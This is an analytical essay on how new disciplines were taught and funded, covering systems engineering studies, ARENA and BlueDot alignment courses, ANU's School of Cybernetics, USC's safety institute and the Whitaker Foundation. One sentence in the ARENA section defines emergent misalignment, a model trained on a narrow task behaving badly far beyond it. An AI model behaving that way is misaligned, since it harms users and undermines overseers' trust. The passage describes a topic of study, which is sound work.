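Even systems engineers long lacked good evidence that their work was effective. In *A Study of Systems Engineering Effectiveness*, Elm (2011) told INCOSE's annual symposium that the value of systems engineering was "appreciated by some, disputed by a few, and not understood by many", and that quantitative evidence was sparse.

In *The Business Case for Systems Engineering Study*, Elm and Goldenson (2012) surveyed 148 projects with a median contract value of about $50 million. For each project, they asked about 51 products of systems engineering, such as lists of requirements and plans for handling risks, and about how well the project was meeting its budget, schedule and technical requirements. They sorted the projects into rough thirds on each measure.

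| Systems engineering on the project | Number of projects | Share in the lowest third for performance | Share in the highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 48 | 52% | 15% |
| Middle | 49 | 29% | 24% |
| Most | 51 | 20% | 57% |

Their measure of association, gamma, is based on every pair of projects that fall in different thirds on both measures. It is the number of pairs in which the project with more systems engineering performed better, minus the number in which it performed worse, divided by the total. Gamma was 0.49, so the project with more systems engineering performed better in about three out of four such pairs. The link was stronger among difficult projects, where the share of high performers rose from 8% to 62%, than among easier ones, where it rose from 23% to 52%.

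The difference is large, but systems engineering may not have caused it. A well-run company with experienced staff will probably keep good lists of requirements and finish on time. Previous experience with similar projects had a gamma of 0.36 in the same survey. A project in trouble may also stop updating its plans, in which case bad performance causes bad systems engineering.

The sample is also a problem. Elm and Goldenson recruited through professional societies with an interest in the answer, and their stated aim was to develop a business case. Most of the projects were American defence work, and the typical one was doing better than planned, although defence contracts have the opposite reputation. They argue that bias in the sample doesn't matter if it is the same at every level of systems engineering. That is true, but they had no way to check whether it was the same. If companies were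 especially reluctant to report projects that had done all the paperwork and still failed, the survey would exaggerate the benefit. Goldenson and Elm (2014) later analysed the same data in *The Business Case for Systems Engineering* and found that the effectiveness of systems engineering differed significantly between defence projects and others.

A teacher also can't use the survey to decide which topics deserve the most hours, because the results for individual topics differ from those of a 2007 survey of 46 projects. Project planning had a gamma of 0.46, up from 0.13 in 2007, though the two surveys asked almost the same questions about it. Monitoring and control rose from −0.13 to 0.38, but the questions on that topic had changed more.

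One of the less prominent results is that companies with a separate systems engineering department produced somewhat more of the documents than companies that spread the work around, yet their projects performed about the same. Elm and Goldenson suggest that a separate department's documents may have less to do with the rest of the project. They call this only a hypothesis, but it would explain fairly well the forms and parked aeroplanes that Wymore saw at Lockheed.

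In his doctoral thesis, *Systems engineering return on investment* (2013), the systems engineer Eric Honour estimated that the best amount for a typical programme to spend on systems engineering is 14.4% of its total cost. IfSE, a British professional body, presents the results to prospective customers. It describes an analysis of 90 projects, in which those that spent 1% on systems engineering overran their budgets by 53% on average and would have gained seven dollars for each extra dollar spent on it. Projects that spent the average of 7% overran by 15% and would have gained $3.50 for each extra dollar.

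These returns come from a curve fitted across different projects. They assume that a project that spent 1% on systems engineering would have moved along the curve if it had spent more, but it may have differed from the 14% projects in many other ways. Elm and Goldenson found no relationship between performance and the share of engineering effort that went into systems engineering. Both findings could be right. Elm and Goldenson fitted a straight line, which can come out flat when the underlying curve peaks in the middle. They also measured systems engineering as a share of one-off engineering work, while Honour measured it as a share of total cost.

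Systems engineering probably helps, particularly on hard projects, but nobody knows by how much. All these studies compare projects, and none compares people with a systems engineering degree to equally able engineers without one, so they don't settle whether trained people do the work better. A separate study, Helix, looked at how individual systems engineers develop.

### Alignment courses in 2026

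Alignment's best-known introductory courses also began as an attempt to collect scattered material. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit training organisation, traces its courses to reading groups at Cambridge in 2021, started when a few people who wanted to work on AI safety couldn't find a course or a career path. Its courses now take 25 to 40 hours each. According to its *Technical AI Safety* course page, it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. The *AI Safety Atlas*, a free online textbook, covers similar topics, and some universities teach the subject too. ML4Good (2026), which runs bootcamps of about nine days for around 20 people, tells applicants that a BlueDot course and a university course are equally good first steps.

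BlueDot Impact says that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have got such roles anyway, since people who finish an AI safety course are much more likely than most to apply for them.

Students also still have much to learn after an introductory course. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a "massive gap" between awareness-level training and the technical skill that selective research fellowships require. TARA, a part-time course in the Asia-Pacific region, was seeking funding to fill that gap, but its description matches how other programmes are organised.

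ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is the most thoroughly documented course at the technical level. It runs in London for four weeks, with an optional week beforehand on neural networks. Participants spend one week on how language models work and on interpretability, the tracing of what happens inside a model. They spend another on reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, and a third on evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. They write code in pairs and can call a teaching assistant when they get stuck. On one day they build GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch. They spend the last week on a small project of their own.

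ARENA received 571 applications for the course that ended in June 2026, and 26 people finished it. On a ten-point scale, their ratings of their own competence rose from 3.0 before the course to 6.0 after it in reinforcement learning, and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations. They guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks. One participant thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation "for it to actually happen".

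These people very likely did learn a lot, since few could build a language model in a day without learning something. But ARENA did not test them at the end, and self-ratings depend on who is doing the rating. The group before them, in January and February, had rated itself at 4.0 in reinforcement learning at the start. The later group came from a larger pool of applicants and included more people who had or were working towards doctorates, yet it rated itself lower. ARENA attributes this to many of them coming from other fields and being especially aware of what they didn't know, in which case the scores partly reflect how modest people were.

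Job placements are no better as a measure. Six of the 26 participants left with confirmed full-time positions in AI safety, but all six had their offers before the course started. Two others were in hiring processes that came from attending. After an earlier course, ARENA reported that eight people finished with offers, and most of them had arrived with those offers. To its credit, ARENA volunteers this information, but it could learn more from a blind comparison of its graduates with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

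ARENA's written curriculum can at least be used outside its own course. TARA teaches it on Saturdays over 14 weeks to people who are working or studying. Liza Tennant, who graduated from an earlier ARENA course, has returned to speak at later ones. Both are small signs that the field can train its own teachers.

Keeping the material current takes more work than it did in systems engineering, where the Air Force's 1969 standard was first revised in 1974. ARENA warns that state-of-the-art techniques can become obsolete "within a matter of months". In early 2026 it completed its largest expansion so far, which included five new exercise sets on alignment science, each meant to take a day or two. One covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly well beyond that task. ARENA also hoped to hire someone to work on the curriculum full-time.

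ARENA's outline has changed far less than its exercises. In 2023 it included neural networks, interpretability, reinforcement learning, training at scale and a final project. Three years later, evaluations had replaced training at scale, and the other headings remained. The basics may be the nearest thing alignment has to unit operations, because someone who can train a small network and look inside it can reuse that skill on future models. These basics are also mostly machine learning, which other departments teach.

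The material on evaluations is closer to alignment's own work, and participants in the 2026 course found the teaching of it least finished. Only one of the 26 chose that week as a favourite. Some asked for clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. In the invented example, the researcher with the chatbot added a baseline on Thursday by asking every question twice without objecting. A course could teach that in an afternoon. Her decision on Friday about whether the flaw deserved another month is much harder to turn into an exercise, and one week of project work leaves little time to find out whether such a decision was right.

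## Teaching a field before it has practitioners: the 3A Institute in Canberra

In 2017, a group at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra set out to create a new branch of engineering for managing AI safely. They advertised for students before the field had a name or any practitioners. By contrast, telephone engineers practised systems engineering for years before any university taught it.

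Their leader was Genevieve Bell, a cultural anthropologist who had worked at the chipmaker Intel for about twenty years. Brian Schmidt, then the university's vice-chancellor (its chief executive), recruited her. She opened the Autonomy, Agency and Assurance Institute, or 3A Institute, in partnership with Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency. The Canberra Times reported that she wanted to create a new applied science within five years, and quoted her as saying, "The good news is this has been done before."

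The ANU School of Cybernetics' *About 3A Institute* describes the three As as questions about "cyber-physical systems", machines that sense their surroundings, compute and act. For example, a town might want a sensor system that closes a riverside road before it floods. Autonomy is about whether the system should close the road itself or alert somebody who can. Agency is about whether it may change its own warning threshold after a wet winter without asking. Assurance is about who checks that it still works after another town installs a copy on a different river. Engineers, lawyers and council officials could each handle part of this, but the founders believed no existing profession prepared anyone to handle all of it.

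### Why the founders did not wait

The institute originally planned to do three years of case studies and then start a master's degree. In early 2018 Bell decided to start the degree straight away. According to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *How do you teach a new branch of engineering into existence?* (2020), she expected the world to change a great deal by 2021 and thought organisations needed people with this training immediately.

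She had also looked at how earlier disciplines began. In a 2020 talk she contrasted computer science and civil engineering, which had thrived, with information science, which had failed to scale up. She advised teaching, studying and theorising a new field at the same time. Her two successful examples are weak support for teaching a field before it has practitioners, though, since people were programming computers and building bridges for a living before universities offered degrees in either field.

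Katherine Daniell, a professor at the institute, had a more ambitious reason. The teachers came from law, physics, anthropology and many other subjects. In *Building a new branch of engineering*, Daniell compared what they could produce together to a salad or a soup, in which the ingredients are still recognisable. She expected the students, who would have to use all of these subjects at once, to turn them into something new, as baking turns ingredients into a cake. She admitted that nobody yet knew whether the result would be a radical departure or "just another turn of system science".

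Bell was right about the pace of change, since case studies from 2018 to 2021 would have ended before ChatGPT came out. But a course can go out of date too. Half the credit in the current degree still comes from building cyber-physical systems, while the newer workshops staff run for teachers and public servants are about large language models. The two overlap somewhat, because many students now put AI into the things they build.

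### The first sixteen students

The institute began recruiting in 2018. It wanted people who could cope with uncertainty and work with others very unlike themselves, and it cared less than usual about academic records. Sixteen people got places. Since the course was completely untried, the institute wanted to pay for all of them, and Microsoft, the accountancy firm KPMG and the Australian bank Macquarie helped to fund scholarships. According to Woroni's *Inside ANU's School of Cybernetics*, an article in the student newspaper, each student received 50,000 Australian dollars, tax-free. (All amounts here are in Australian dollars.)

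From February to November 2019 the students went to seminars and workshops, studied existing systems through industry cases, and learned enough programming, electronics and networking to build systems of their own. In early 2020 each student did a final project with a company or research partner. The students also recorded video diaries, filled in surveys and reviewed the courses with staff, who changed the content and teaching methods during the year. The staff turned some of the material into short courses and tried them out at large Australian companies.

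Half of the students wanted to go on to doctorates, which the staff had not predicted. Five of them started a new three-year PhD in August 2020 (ANU School of Cybernetics, *The 3Ai PhD sculpting a landscape of practice*, 2020).

The master's is still small and intensive. According to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Master of Applied Cybernetics Application pack for study in 2027*, it takes one year, admits at most 20 people and does not require them to know how to code. One course is about framing questions, another uses case studies, and a year-long course is about building things. Students also complete 140 hours of professional experience for no academic credit.

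The ANU School of Cybernetics' *2026 Masters Demo Day showcase* (2026) gives examples of what its students build. One student made a device that gives early warning of floods by measuring how waterlogged the soil is. Another built a machine that listens to a person's beat and raps in time with it. A third put two moving orbs on rails that interpret the same kind of motion data differently. The projects are inventive, but it would be hard to guess from them what job the students are training for.

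### From institute to school

In 2021 the institute became the ANU School of Cybernetics. It took the name of Wiener's field because that field had also treated people, machines and their surroundings as one system. Bell became vice-chancellor of ANU in January 2024, and Daniell took over the School.

That October, Bell's administration began a restructuring called Renew ANU. It aimed to cut the annual budget by $250 million, which the national audit office puts at 16.5% of the university's 2024 spending. The restructuring made her very unpopular with staff, and she resigned in September 2025. The university has since abandoned the plan. According to Future Campus' *ANU Plans To Spend Its Way Out Of Deficit* (2026), the 2025 deficit was $45 million, less than half of what management had feared. The chief financial officer attributed this partly to savings made that year.

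Bell remains a professor at the School but is on leave. The university suspended her in January 2026 over allegations about a promotion there. An independent investigator found in March that the allegations were not substantiated, and the university reinstated her the next day, as Future Campus reported in *The Week That Was* (2026).

The most detailed outside account of the School is *Inside cybernetics, ANU-style*, which the journalist Julie Hare published in The Hare Report in mid-2026. It is hostile and relies on confidential documents and unnamed insiders. There is little to check it against, because the university declined to answer many of her questions. Another journalist, Claire Fenwicke, made a freedom of information request, *Cybernetics marking anomaly concerns, Academic Board* (2025), for information including student, staff and scholarship numbers. The university sent her a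 notice of practical refusal and treated the request as withdrawn when she did not reply within 14 days.

According to Hare's documents, the School cost $7 million in 2023 and brought in $258,000 from fees, donations and research income. It had the equivalent of 28.2 full-time students. If all of them had paid $39,925, the fee for Australians in 2027, the School would have received about $1.1 million, so scholarships explain only a small part of the gap. The $7 million covered the whole School, including its research, so it overstates the cost of teaching a master's student. Even so, the university's School of Music, which Bell's plan had marked for cuts because it was expensive, lost only about $3 million while teaching 138 students.

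One of Hare's criticisms, that the master's has a 30% dropout rate, looks wrong. She bases it on 121 people having enrolled since 2019 and 89 having graduated, but she also reports that 15 were enrolled at the time and another eight were active but not enrolled. If the 121 include these 23, only nine people had left without the degree.

A former senior academic told Hare that there might be a case for the subsidy. Computing at ANU makes a large profit, mostly from undergraduates and international students, but has few postgraduates. A school that attracts postgraduates from many fields could be worth paying for out of that profit. This argument is reasonable, but it applies equally to any small graduate programme and doesn't show that the university should choose cybernetics.

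### Successors, patrons and skill

The School has slowly begun to train its own successors. Its first two PhD students graduated in January 2026, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *First Cybernetics PhD Graduates* (2026), and neither was one of the five who had started in August 2020. Doctorates often overrun, and that group began during a pandemic. One graduate, Ned Cooper, now works on human-AI interaction at Cornell University. That is a good outcome for him, but his post is in a field that already existed, and Ben-David and Collins would ask whether he teaches cybernetics. The School advertises its master's as the world's only one in applied cybernetics. That is a poor sign for a discipline after seven years of teaching, because it means no other university has copied the degree.

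It is harder to say whether the School could survive the loss of its founder, Bell, and its first patron, Data61. Bell has not been director since early 2024, and the School is still teaching and has recruited for 2027. But she ran the university for twenty of the months after she left the School, so it had not really lost her during that time. CSIRO, the national science agency, is merging its digital and manufacturing research, which will end Data61, according to the CSIRO Staff Association's *CSIRO pulls the plug on Data61 with manufacturing amalgamation* (2026).

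Companies were never the main funder. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *What is cybernetics?* lists ten organisations that have given more than $10,000 since 2021, including Microsoft, KPMG, the Department of Defence and the Commonwealth Bank. But in 2023 all outside income came to less than 4% of the School's costs, and the university had to cover the rest. The loss of university money has so far affected the School only mildly. Between 2023 and September 2025, by Hare's figures, its administrative and technical staff fell from the equivalent of 20 full-time posts to 8, while its academic staff rose from 18 to 22.

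There is almost no evidence on whether graduates do the work better than other people. The university reviewed the master's in 2025 and reaccredited it for five years. *2025, Five Years in the Wild* (2025), by the ANU School of Cybernetics, quotes the review as calling the degree "absolutely exemplary", but this is a judgement about the course, and the School chose the quotation. According to a whistleblower's figures in Woroni, 91% of the grades between 2019 and 2024 were high distinctions, the top mark, and nobody failed. The university replied that small cohorts often have higher grades. That may well be true of a carefully selected group, but employers still can't use the grades to tell strong graduates from weak ones.

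Some of this probably comes from teaching the field before it had practitioners. The 2019 students were helping to invent the course, so their teachers had no established standard for failing anyone. According to Woroni, all sixteen got high distinctions.

Graduates' job titles are not much better evidence. The School says its graduates have gone on to doctorates and to senior roles in digital technology, data and AI in government, non-profits and industry, but it doesn't say how many took each path. Applicants need a record of "intellectual leadership" in their own field to get in, so many would presumably have reached senior roles anyway.

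### Whether to teach first

The best argument for teaching first is that a course gathers people. A research programme of case studies would have employed a few academics, who would have written papers mostly for other academics. The degree brought in sixteen people from different occupations for a year, and enough of them wanted to continue that the institute could start a PhD. It also let the staff find out quickly which material made sense to people outside their own discipline. Hundreds of people, many of them public servants, have since taken the School's shorter programmes, some of which grew out of the degree.

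Students can say in their feedback what they found clear or exciting, but they can't know what they will need in a job that doesn't exist yet. Wymore, at Arizona, could watch people attempting systems engineering. The staff in Canberra had industry cases and partners' projects, which showed them organisations using technology but nobody practising the new branch of engineering.

Employers do not seem to be asking for the graduates by name, either. The School's careers advice for 2027 applicants mentions many sectors but no occupation, and says that some students return to their current employer and use the degree to advance or change direction. The sponsors' support does not prove that there is such demand, since paying for a scholarship is a much smaller commitment than creating a post. In *Reflecting on 2 years of the 3A Institute*, Bell wrote that her team was starting to work out professional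 standards, which might have given employers something to ask for, but the careers advice does not mention any.

Bell could reasonably reply that employers never ask for a kind of graduate who doesn't exist, so someone has to train the first ones. That was a fair answer in 2019. It is weaker now, though 89 graduates spread over several sectors are still too few for most employers to have met one. The degree may also help people who already have careers make better decisions about technology, even if their job titles never change. But that would make it a good professional course, and the founders wanted a new branch of engineering within five years. When applicants ask whether the degree is in science or engineering, the School answers that it is in cybernetics, which it now describes more modestly as a "tool for navigating major societal transformations".

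Starting with teaching seems to be a good way to gather people but a poor way to find out what they need to know. Alignment courses are in a better position because some companies and research groups already employ alignment researchers, and teachers can watch them work. Teachers can't do this for some parts of the subject, such as checking an AI system's work when no human expert can follow it. A full degree in those parts would repeat the Canberra experiment, including its drawbacks. A few weeks of teaching for people who already have jobs in AI safety would be a cheaper way to start, and would be more useful if the teachers asked them a year later what they had used.

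## University departments and the money behind them

The Canberra school depends on a university that covers most of its costs. For a new field to offer degrees, at least one university has to do this, and patrons have tried to arrange it in different ways. From 1952 the US Air Force paid the University of Southern California (USC) to teach aviation safety. From 1976 the Whitaker Foundation paid universities across the United States to take up biomedical engineering, which applies engineering to medical problems. Both patrons eventually stopped paying. USC closed its safety institute in the 1990s, but biomedical engineering departments are still common in American engineering schools.

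### The safety institute in Los Angeles

The Air Force lost many aircraft and crews to accidents in the years after the Second World War. According to USC Viterbi, the engineering school of the University of Southern California, commanders at a base in San Bernardino wanted a centre to teach officers how to prevent crashes and investigate them scientifically. USC had done aeronautical research for the military and was close to the aircraft factories. It won the contract, and its first class began on 1 September 1952. The teachers came from engineering, psychology, management and communications.

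The courses grew into the Institute of Safety and Systems Management, which awarded bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees. It also taught on military bases around the world. Ford and Gardiner (1987), in *Bringing the Results of the Bonneville Project to the Classroom*, counted 70 study centres in the United States, Europe and the Pacific. The degree offered at these centres was in systems management, the running of large technical programmes, rather than in safety. Most off-campus students were middle managers from industry and the armed forces.

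In March 1987 USC decided to give most of these centres away. The Los Angeles Times article *USC May Deal Major Program to U of Denver* (1987) reported that the University of Denver was to take over 1,800 students at 56 locations and about 30 teachers. The programme earned USC about $2 million a year after costs, and some twenty institutions had shown interest in it. USC's administrators worried that it had outgrown its academic base in Los Angeles. Hal Hendrick, the institute's interim director, said that large off-campus programmes "have a history of being associated with institutions of lesser quality".

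USC was therefore willing to lose money to protect its reputation. Under the agreement, it would share Denver's revenue for five years, until about 1992 if the agreement ran as planned. The Air Force courses at USC ended in 1993, so within about a year the university had probably lost two of its financial reasons for keeping the institute.

Accounts of the closure date it to either 1992 or 1997, and the records fit 1997 much better. USC's catalogue entry of May 1995, *Institute of Safety and Systems Management*, still lists five degrees. Rahimi's *Curriculum Vitae* (2015) lists a professorship at the institute until 1997 and two federal training grants, totaling $428,000, that ran from 1994 to 1997. The catalogue that USC (1997) published that May does not list the institute among the university's schools. The university apparently closed it after a strategic review and gave its students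 two years' notice. The 1992 date may reflect confusion with the end of the Air Force's courses.

By 1995 the institute had much of what cybernetics had lacked. USC's *Courses of Instruction, page 3* describes nearly thirty safety courses, on subjects including fault trees, industrial poisons, fire prevention and the behaviour of car tyres. But the staff list shows six full professors, eleven associate professors and no assistant professors, the rank at which American universities usually hire people at the start of their careers. Students could take bachelor's and master's degrees in safety there, but the only doctorate was in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together. This is a serious gap for a field that hopes to train its own successors, because anyone who wanted to become a professor of safety had to get a doctorate in something else.

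### What USC kept

Mansour Rahimi moved to USC's department of industrial and systems engineering in 1997. At the institute he had taught safety engineering, system safety and the human causes of accidents. The courses he lists after the move include project management, human-computer interaction and industrial ecology, and none has "safety" in its title. His research shifted largely to the environmental effects of products and freight, though he still occasionally studied railway crossings or truck collisions.

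This was a good career, and USC treated him decently by finding him a department. But the department needed someone to teach industrial engineering, so he became an industrial engineer. Heinz von Foerster, a cybernetician with a chair in electrical engineering, had been in much the same position at Illinois.

Najmedin Meshkati, another of the eleven associate professors, went to civil engineering and continued to teach safety. His USC page, *Professor Najmedin (Najm) Meshkati*, describes him as the only full-time faculty member to have taught continuously in the aviation safety programme for thirty years. This programme, which consists of short courses for people who already work in aviation, is the part of the institute that survived, and it has done very well.

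USC Viterbi Engineer's *Aircraft Accident Investigation* (2003) describes USC's aviation safety classes as "short, expensive and full". They lasted from two to ten days, and students earned a certificate after 200 hours. Airlines, manufacturers, police departments and government agencies sent their staff. According to the magazine, about 80% of American aircraft accident investigators and about half of the world's had taken courses there. Most of the teachers were experienced investigators and pilots, and almost none had academic credentials. The director, Michael Barr, recruited them from the same group as the students. He did not plan to offer a degree, because a graduate without aviation experience "wouldn't be employable". The USC Aviation Safety and Security Program's *Aviation Safety & Security at USC* (2017) puts the program's size at 20 courses and nearly 1,000 students a year.

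USC made no academic claims for its certificate for working investigators, which probably explains the courses' survival better than profit does, since the off-campus degree was profitable too. The university did not have to worry about whether teaching on a distant air base merited a USC degree, or employ a professor for every subject. Employers paid because they needed investigators, partly as a result of safety standards and law.

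The short courses are evidence that a field can last without departments. They outlived their first patron and have taught a skill for more than seventy years, with one regular professor among the teachers. But they still depend on a large industry to give people experience before and after the course, and ten days in a classroom is not enough to develop a new method of investigation. It is also unclear how much the training helps. USC Viterbi credits the programme with part of the large improvement in airline safety, but the aircraft, the airports and the rules all changed over the same period.

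### How the Whitaker Foundation bought departments

Uncas Whitaker, an engineer who made a fortune from electrical connectors, died in 1975. He and his wife left $131 million to a foundation. He did not say which field it should support, and he asked but did not require his trustees to spend all the money within forty years. The trustees, who were relatives and associates, chose biomedical engineering because he had cared about it.

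The field had an unusual funding problem, in that even an excellent project could have no suitable funder. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, regularly rejected proposals with a lot of engineering in them and considered them the job of the National Science Foundation. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, the National Science Foundation thought engineering proposals with a lot of medicine in them belonged at the NIH.

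The foundation began with research grants to individuals, mostly people in their first academic jobs. Peter Ma, who worked on scaffolds for regrowing cartilage, said that at that stage he "was not prepared to compete in the NIH arena" (Bloom, 2005, *A catalyst of the bioengineering field plans its farewell*). Darrell Irvine, who got one of the last grants, thought the NIH would almost certainly have turned him down because he had a short record and little data. By 2005 the grant had helped him get results to show the NIH, a much richer funder. Ma and Irvine are only two satisfied recipients, but the problem they describe is common among new professors, and it is worse in a field that reviewers don't recognise. Close to 1,500 faculty members eventually received these grants, and more than 400 graduate students received fellowships.

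But grants to individuals did not create departments for the field. Miles Gibbons, who ran the foundation until 2000, told Waleson in *Beyond Five Percent* that professors and students were interested but deans and provosts tended to resist. In 1988 the foundation started offering universities up to $5 million each, a sum he and his advisers had chosen to be "large enough to entice universities to create those departments" and to support young faculty, graduate students and some laboratory space.

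In 1991 the trustees decided to do this on a much larger scale and to spend the whole endowment within fifteen years. In Philanthropy Roundtable's *Going for Broke*, Gibbons explains that annual spending had to double or triple to pay for new professors, laboratories, courses and fellowships. The trustees expected to give about $600 million, but the stock market boom raised the total above $800 million, of which more than $710 million went to biomedical engineering.

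Three universities' own announcements suggest what different amounts could buy: UW–Madison's *Biomedical Engineering Program Receives $1 Million Boost* (1997); the University of Michigan's *$3 million for biomedical engineering department, research center* (2007, about a grant from the 1990s); and BU Today's *A milestone for biomedical engineering*.

| University | Whitaker money | What the university planned or did |
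|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin–Madison | $1 million | Two new professors, a teaching laboratory, fellowships, and new bachelor's and doctoral degrees |
| Michigan | $3 million | A new department and a research centre shared with the medical school |
| Boston | $14 million | Twelve new professors, new laboratories and courses, and part of a new building |

Boston University had to add $18 million of its own, or about $1.29 for every dollar from the foundation, and had to finish within five years. Its twelve new professors held secondary appointments in eight other departments, including physics and ophthalmology. This was politically astute, because departments that might have resented a new one got some extra staff.

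### What a permanent post does

Universities contribute matching money, but they contribute more by paying salaries after a grant ends. Suppose a foundation has $5 million and a researcher costs $200,000 a year. The foundation could pay five researchers for five years, which buys 25 years of work. Or it could give the $5 million to a university that agrees to hire five permanent professors and to pay them itself from the sixth year. If each professor stays for 25 years, the field gets 125 years of work, and the university pays $20 million for 100 of those years.

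The example shows why a patron would want such a deal. It also makes the deans look less stubborn, since accepting $5 million meant taking on a $20 million commitment to a subject that might not last.

A permanent professor also has reasons to build up the field that a researcher on a short contract lacks. She needs doctoral students to do her research, and they need jobs, so she will argue for more posts at her own university and recommend her students to other universities. When her department controls its own hiring, she can also win promotion for good biomedical engineering without having to meet the different standards of electrical engineers or physiologists. Charles Cain, who led the programme at Michigan before it became a department, wanted these powers, along with control over the curriculum and the laboratories. Ben-David and Collins meant something close to this when they said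 that a new idea needs a new occupational role.

USC's safety institute had seventeen senior professors in 1995, presumably many with permanent posts, and it still closed. Permanent posts protect a field only if their holders have to stay in it, and USC had to keep employing those professors but did not have to keep safety as a subject.

Biomedical engineers also had more places to work. There were about 75 biomedical engineering departments by 2006, while few universities had anything like USC's institute, so a professor who fell out with one dean could move to another university and still be a biomedical engineer. Rankings also gave deans a reason to keep these departments open, but USC's institute had too few rivals for a ranking to protect it. Michigan noted in its announcement that its programme ranked among the ten best in the country, and Boston University's president was proud that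 his was one of the top programmes.

Biomedical engineering's other advantage was income from other sources, since it attracted many students and its professors could increasingly win NIH grants. Two cases are too few to show which advantage mattered more. The two also reinforced each other, because strong departments attract both students and grants.

### What would have happened anyway

Shu Chien, a professor of bioengineering in San Diego, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the field would have developed without the foundation but "would have taken 20 more years" (*Engineering a Foundation's Demise*, 2006). He knew the field well, but his estimate can't be tested, and people rarely play down the influence of a benefactor that is about to close.

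His own review of the field, Chien (2004), also credits strong support from the NIH and the National Science Foundation. *BME education after Whitaker*, a set of slides about the Whitaker Foundation's closure, lists the foundation as only one of four reasons for growth, along with new technology, a better understanding of biology, and students who wanted challenging and useful work. But the foundation's spokesman told Bloom that for years it was the only institution in the country that gave the field organised support. These statements are consistent if the foundation was nearly the only supporter in the 1970s and one of many by the 1990s.

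The growth in the number of departments suggests that the foundation's money helped, but doesn't prove it. There were 22 departments in the early 1990s and about 80 by the time the foundation had finished, an increase of about 58. Waleson credits the foundation with supporting the creation of at least 30, so up to about 28 may have started without a founding grant. Peter Katona, the foundation's last president, explained these by saying that universities that had received nothing copied those that had. A sceptic could say that these universities wanted such a department anyway, and that the foundation paid some of the others to do what they would soon have done without its money.

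The dates when departments opened would help settle this. If Katona is right, new departments should have appeared first among the direct competitors of universities that had won grants, whereas the sceptic would expect them wherever student demand was highest, whether or not a competitor had a grant.

The effect of the largest awards is the hardest to assess. The foundation gave only three Leadership Awards, including one to Boston University, and reserved them for universities that were already national leaders in the field. These would probably have grown anyway, though perhaps without the new building. The evidence that the earlier awards made a difference is more convincing. If deans and other university administrators really were resisting new departments in 1988, a sum chosen to change their minds very likely changed some of them. Gibbons is not a neutral source on this, but his account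 fits the amount of money universities contributed. The foundation probably sped up the field's growth by many years, though Chien's figure of twenty is best read as a guess.

It is unclear whether the funded people did better work. Philanthropy Roundtable reports that the 1,500 engineers whose careers the foundation launched produced more than 200 significant products or devices, more than 100 companies and 278 patents. This is impressive, but it attributes everything they did afterwards to the foundation. There are also few good rejected applicants to compare them with, because the foundation could fund "virtually every highly rated proposal" during the stock market boom, as Katona told the Chronicle.

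### After the money stopped

The foundation spent about fifteen years preparing to close, which is rare. It moved its office to a suburb of Washington to be near policymakers, and from the mid-1990s it told other funders about its plans and encouraged them to support the field. It also gave the American Institute for Medical and Biological Engineering, the field's umbrella organisation, a five-year grant that provided most of the money for a Washington office. The grant was only $625,000, according to The Scientist's *Bioengineers Soon to Have Headquarters in Washington, DC*.

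In 2000 the field got its own institute within the NIH, the National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering. Physics Today's *New NIH Institute Seeks to Serve Physicists and Engineers in Medicine* reported that some scientists said politics had driven its creation and that it might stifle creativity. They may have been right, but the institute expected to award $270 million in grants in 2006, nearly four times as much as the Whitaker Foundation had ever given in a year. The Wallace H. Coulter Foundation, which started in 1998, went on supporting the field for nearly two decades, according to AIMBE, the umbrella organisation.

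According to the slides, good students would find other fellowships and the number of programmes would grow more slowly. The second prediction carried the comment "(good?)". Another prediction was that people would miss the grants for new professors most. This makes sense, because the NIH could replace the money more easily than the willingness to fund someone without a record.

Some researchers worried that the foundation had trained more biomedical engineers than employers could hire, and Katona admitted that he sometimes worried about this too. The foundation's staff responded by citing a government forecast that jobs in the field would grow by 31% through 2012, compared with 14% for the whole economy. But a growth rate alone doesn't show whether there would be enough jobs for the graduates. In a field with 1,000 jobs, 31% growth would add 310, which is enough for 200 graduates but far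 too few for 2,000.

The other problem was that professors and most of their students needed different things from the field. Professors won promotion partly through research grants, so their departments became more research-oriented. But most graduates would go into industry, and the accreditors required them to have designed something. Some departments let students submit a research project instead, and were told in the slides to stop. People with permanent posts will keep a field going, but they will also steer it towards work that advances their own careers.

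### Alignment's posts and patrons

Alignment has had university centres and individual professors rather than departments. The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016 with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. Its leader, Stuart Russell, was already a well-known computer science professor there. Open Philanthropy, long the field's largest philanthropic funder, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money has come from one couple, Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

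A field can survive dependence on a single fortune. Biomedical engineering relied on the Whitaker money for years, but the trustees had a closing date and arranged for richer funders to take over before it arrived. Alignment has some possible successor funders. The US National Science Foundation ran a joint programme with Open Philanthropy on the safety of machine learning systems in 2023. In Britain, public money has supported doctoral training in safe and trusted AI at King's College London and Imperial College since 2019, and the government's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025, with contributions from companies and foundations. These programmes widen the field's support, but a project grant or a doctoral place does not oblige a university to keep anyone in the subject once the money has gone.

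The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied AI risk and other threats to humanity, shows that even a research unit with funding may not stay open. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of up to about £13.4 million over three years, much of it conditional on hiring. In 2020 the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, froze its hiring and fundraising. The institute closed in April 2024. As at USC, the university could close a unit that had outside income, and the unit had no department of its own to defend it.

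An alignment professor would also be tempted to leave for industry. Biomedical engineers can leave too, but AI companies offer alignment researchers direct access to the most advanced models as well as high pay. Companies are less reliable than universities for training successors, however, because they can move researchers to other work whenever their priorities change and have no duty to teach other employers' future staff.

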